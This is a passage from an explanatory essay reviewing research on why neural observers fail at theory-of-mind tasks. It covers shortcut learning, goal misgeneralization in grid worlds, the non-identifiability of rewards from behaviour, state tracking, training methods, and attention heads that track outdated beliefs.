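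If the two rules disagree in a share d of the test scenes, the nearest-object rule scores 1 − d, so the same observer's score changes with the mix of scenes. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark balances the distances, and networks biased towards the nearer object scored close to 50% on it.

The training loss helps to explain why a network might settle for the wrong rule. With two objects, an observer that knows only the nearest-object rule does best by giving the nearest object a probability of 90%. Its average loss is then

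−0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.33

The preference rule would reduce the loss to zero, but the network would have to learn to use the actor's past episodes. If the rules disagree in only 1% of scenes, the loss is already 0.06 without the preference rule, so learning it would reduce the loss only slightly. If the rules never disagree, learning it would not reduce the loss at all.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how rare such disagreements can be before training fails. Their agents were learning their own goals rather than inferring another agent's, but the problem has the same form. In one grid world, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish.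 In a third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the wrong goal is to collect keys for their own sake.

The researchers varied the share of training maps that separated the right goal from the wrong one, and tested the mice on maps that separated them. With ordinary random sampling, the mice pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of training maps separated the two. In the dish world, about 1% was enough. An observer trained on the 90/10 scenes above would therefore be near the 10% threshold and might well learn the right rule.

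The threshold fell when the researchers trained the mice more often on maps with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the mouse earned. In the corner world, every version of this method worked when 1% of maps separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one map in 100,000, but it required calculating the best possible reward exactly. When the same method had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than random sampling in the key world.

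Someone training an observer could similarly repeat the scenes it predicts worst. But prediction error is a cruder guide than regret, because it would also be high in scenes where the actor moved at random.

Shortcuts are common in written tests too. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to suggest shortcuts for eight theory-of-mind datasets, then turned them into rules and scored them. Together with a check for telltale wording, this flagged four of the eight datasets. One rule for Hi-ToM, a set of stories about nested beliefs, answers a question about where Anne thinks Bob thinks an object is by naming the object's location when Anne left. It gets 95% right overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions.

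The researchers also trained models on ExploreToM, another dataset they had flagged. The score of a model with seven billion weights rose from 62% to about 95% on ExploreToM but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has a shortcut too, so the drop is an imperfect measure of lost reasoning, but it shows that what the model learned from ExploreToM didn't help it on Hi-ToM.

### Goals that behaviour can't settle

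A test can expose a shortcut by including scenes in which it fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described an ambiguity that no scene can expose. They split an actor into a reward function R, which specifies what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any rewards, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce π. Take the actor that walks left along the corridor to A. Its behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

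- It wants to reach A and plans well.
- It wants nothing and walks left out of habit.
- It values each step to the left for its own sake.
- It wants to stay away from A and always picks the worst action for that goal.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "habit" description consists of that program and a few extra lines, which makes it about as simple as any description can be. The last description reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards, and two reversals cancel out:

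(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The second description is therefore about as simple as the first, so an observer can't use simplicity to decide whether the actor loves A or hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as sensible planning, and can't get these from observation alone.

Their further claim, that the true description of a person is more complex than the "habit" one, rests on informal arguments. One objection is that a complicated account of someone's goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate their behavior, just as complicated physical laws may be the shortest account of what happens in the world. This objection does not affect the sign-reversal argument. The single assumption that actors usually pursue what they want would resolve the sign-reversal case, but many less extreme mistakes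 about an actor's planning would remain.

This ambiguity matters when an observer has to name an actor's goal or help with it, and has no labelled goals to learn from. It can't explain why the 2021 networks mispredicted where an actor would walk, because the competing descriptions all predict the same path.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn actors' planning habits together with their goals. They simulated 12 kinds of actor in 14 × 14 grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned optimally. Five others gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, took detours to avoid such temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, overestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, or underestimated it. The remaining six were noisy versions of these.

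The observer was a neural network that learned an approximate planner from 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of them. In the other, they supplied no rewards. They first trained the network to plan like an optimal actor, then let it adjust its planner and the inferred rewards together. Each version's score was the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred. Averaged over the 12 actors, the version given true rewards scored 89.5% and the version given none scored 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed a noisy but otherwise rational actor, and 67.0% when it assumed an optimal one.

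The table gives results for the optimal actor, including how well each method predicted the actor's moves after the walls had changed.

| Planner used by the observer | Reward earned with the inferred goals (%) | Moves predicted with new walls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 88.5 | 63.6 |
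| Learned, with neither | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When nothing constrained the planner to sensible behaviour, the network predicted moves best, even on changed maps, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner predicted moves poorly but inferred useful goals. Its low accuracy may be partly due to ties, because several moves are often equally good and only the one the actor made counts as correct.

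In Shah and colleagues' appendix, exact planning beat learned planning only when its assumptions about the actor were roughly right. When the optimal actor became noisy, the exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7%. Its average over all 12 actors was 71.9%, well below both learned versions. These results complicate the paper's conclusion that a learned planner loses more accuracy by being approximate than it gains by adapting to biases.

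Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions an observer can make about an actor and still infer its preferences correctly. If the actor really follows the softmax rule, the observer can infer from its full behaviour how it would rank every possible policy in that environment. The inferred ranking stays correct if the observer has the wrong β, but no other mistake about the actor is safe in general. Overlooking a habit, such as fetching the farther block first, is one of these unsafe mistakes. An observer that wrongly assumes the softmax rule can still identify the best policy, if not the full ranking, as long as the actor's most probable move is always the best one.

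They also proved that these guarantees disappear when the effects of actions change, such as when a wall moves. Suppose a wall prevents an actor from entering a cell from the north. An observer then can't learn from the actor's behaviour how much it would value entering that way, so two reward functions that were equivalent with the wall in place may differ greatly once it is gone. This is a worst case, and an observer that assumes actors want objects, however they reach them, avoids the problem in this example.

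Irrational behaviour can make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational actor avoids a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers, while an optimistic actor risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer can infer from this choice which reward the optimistic actor values more, but only if the observer knows that the actor is optimistic.

### Losing track of what happened

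An observer can also fail before it infers any goals, by misreading an event or forgetting where something is. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called PDDL-MIND to measure how much this matters for language models. PDDL is a formal language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what changes after it. The researchers defined seven actions this way, including "move", "open", "grab" and "tell". A language model translates a story into these actions, and an ordinary program carries them out one by one, skipping any that are impossible. The language model then answers the question using the resulting list of states.

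The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on three question sets about household activities and conversations.

| Question set | Story only | Translated events | Verified states | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 |
| FanToM | 45.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 87.5 |

With verified states, GPT-4o made 70% fewer errors on MMToM-QA and 81% fewer on MuMa-ToM than with the story alone. The FanToM row is a rougher comparison because its first score covers a different mix of questions. Translating the story contributed more than verifying the states, accounting for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 on MuMa-ToM. Most of the improvement on MMToM-QA was in inferring intent. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about goals and from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs.

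The researchers inspected 40 of the remaining errors, and in 27 of them the list of states was right but the conclusion was wrong. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. The food-truck study tested this kind of inference, where the student's decision to walk past a truck revealed his preferences.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly through unreliable parsing and state tracking. But their hand-written rules also record what each person has seen and heard, which is much of what false-belief questions test. In Standoff, the hardest part to learn was the one that determined when the rival could see. So PDDL-MIND arguably takes over some theory-of-mind reasoning from the language model.

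These results apply to only some of the grid-world failures. IRENE received the exact position of every object in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and still scored at chance on preferences, so misread events can't be the main cause of that failure. Poor state tracking is a more likely cause in Standoff, where treats are hidden in boxes and networks often failed on new sequences even without a rival.

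### Training on answers or on reasoning

Zhong and colleagues also compared ways of training a pretrained model on the datasets they hadn't flagged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answers. Their reinforcement learning version uses GRPO, the algorithm also used to train MindZero. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and gets one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.

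The table gives accuracy in percent for models with seven billion parameters. OpenToM consists of stories, ToMATO of conversations, and MMToM-QA of household scenes with images.

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM second-order questions, trained on first-order only | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO second-order questions, trained on first-order only | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
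| MMToM-QA scenes moved to five new settings, such as outer space | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM stories with a decisive detail changed | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO, trained on OpenToM | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |

(The paper prints 69.0 for supervised training in the new settings, but the five scores it lists average 67.0.)

The nine-point lead on OpenToM's second-order questions is substantial, because the two methods were almost equal on first-order ones, at 95% and 93%. But reinforcement still scored below the 87.7% that the same model reached when its training included second-order questions.

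The models also differed in more than their training method, because the supervised model answered without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model averaged 78.7% on OpenToM, below the supervised model's 83.1%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the lead. The comparison didn't include supervised training on written reasoning, which would test whether the reasoning explains it.

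The ranking also depends on the data. On ExploreToM, both methods that answered directly slightly outscored the one that reasoned. Zhong and colleagues think this is why an earlier study by Lu and colleagues, which used ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, favoured supervised training. Careful reasoning doesn't raise the score if a shortcut is enough to get the answers right.

None of these tests used a grid world, and they started with models that had already learned a great deal about people. Most of the grid-world observers were trained from scratch and produced no written reasoning. The nine-point gain is therefore a reason to try the method in grid worlds, but we can't use it to estimate how much the method would help there.

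### A general mechanism for outdated information

Sahin and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that respond to outdated beliefs and photographs. The same heads also respond to an outdated copy in a computer program. In Python, "b = a" makes both names refer to the same list, so b changes when a changes. But "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of the list, so b keeps its old contents when a changes, just as Sally keeps her old belief because she missed the move.

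To find these heads, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the information was outdated. They copied one head's output from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the model's answer shifted. The pattern of effects across all 1,920 heads was similar for beliefs and code (correlation of 0.90) and for beliefs and photographs (0.76).

They then pushed the heads' activity in the direction that marks outdated information. A direction calculated from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from beliefs did, and a direction calculated from code had 75% of the effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, at 36% of the full effect.

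Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on what the term means. If it means attributing beliefs to others and predicting their behaviour from those beliefs, it doesn't matter whether the same machinery also handles photographs. People do seem to have more specialised machinery, since one brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs (ones that no longer match the scene). But a machine could have the ability without working the way people do.

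The stronger objection is that detecting outdated information is only a small part of theory of mind. A photograph has no goals or actions to predict. To predict what Sally will do, an observer also has to work out what she saw, keep her beliefs separate from Anne's, and combine them with what she wants. The stories in this study made most of that easy because they had two possible answers, one change, and a plain statement of who knew about it. I would call the mechanism one component of theory of mind, so passing a simple false-belief test is weak evidence for the rest.

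A mechanism like this should work well on new content but less well on new sequences of events. The researchers didn't test longer sequences, but they cite results on ExploreToM stories chosen to be difficult, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%. In grid worlds, the finding is relevant to Standoff and ToMnet's swap test, where an actor's information can become outdated. It can't explain errors about preferences in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, because the actors there see everything.

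### What data and structure should change

The explanations make different predictions about what would help.

| Explanation | More of the same data | More varied data | Built-in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Little help | Helps if the shortcut fails in the new scenes | Helps if it rules out the shortcut |
| Goals that behaviour can't settle | No help | Helps if the observer knows some goals or how the actor plans | Necessary, but harmful if wrong |
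| Losing track of events | Some help | Helps with new kinds of events | An exact tracker helps, even without retraining |
| Training method | Little help | Helps more if the method rewards reasoning | Written reasoning may replace some of it |

There is little evidence on whether more training or scale alone helps, and most of it is negative. In the dish world, much longer training made the mice only slightly more robust. In 2018, Aru and Vicente predicted in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* that scaling up the deep learning of the time would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind. Progress since then isn't a clean test of this, because newer models differ in data and training methods as well as size.

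More varied data should help only when the new examples distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. The pedestrian network, whose belief estimates hardly affected its predictions, would need more trips on which a false belief changes the destination. Agents in Yōkai would need partners with different conventions, since more games with the same partner only reinforce the private code. Adding other kinds of examples can even reduce performance, as when the barrier episodes lowered IRENE's multi-agent score.

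The case for built-in structure is strongest when an observer has to infer unlabelled goals, because the task requires some assumption about planning. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues more broadly that a human-like theory of mind probably needs built-in assumptions about rational action, partly because standard neural networks had trouble separating appearance from reality. The heads in Qwen2.5-14B now make a distinction of this kind, which the model learned without anyone designing a part for it. That weakens the argument for building in belief tracking, but an observer still needs assumptions about how actors turn their goals into actions.
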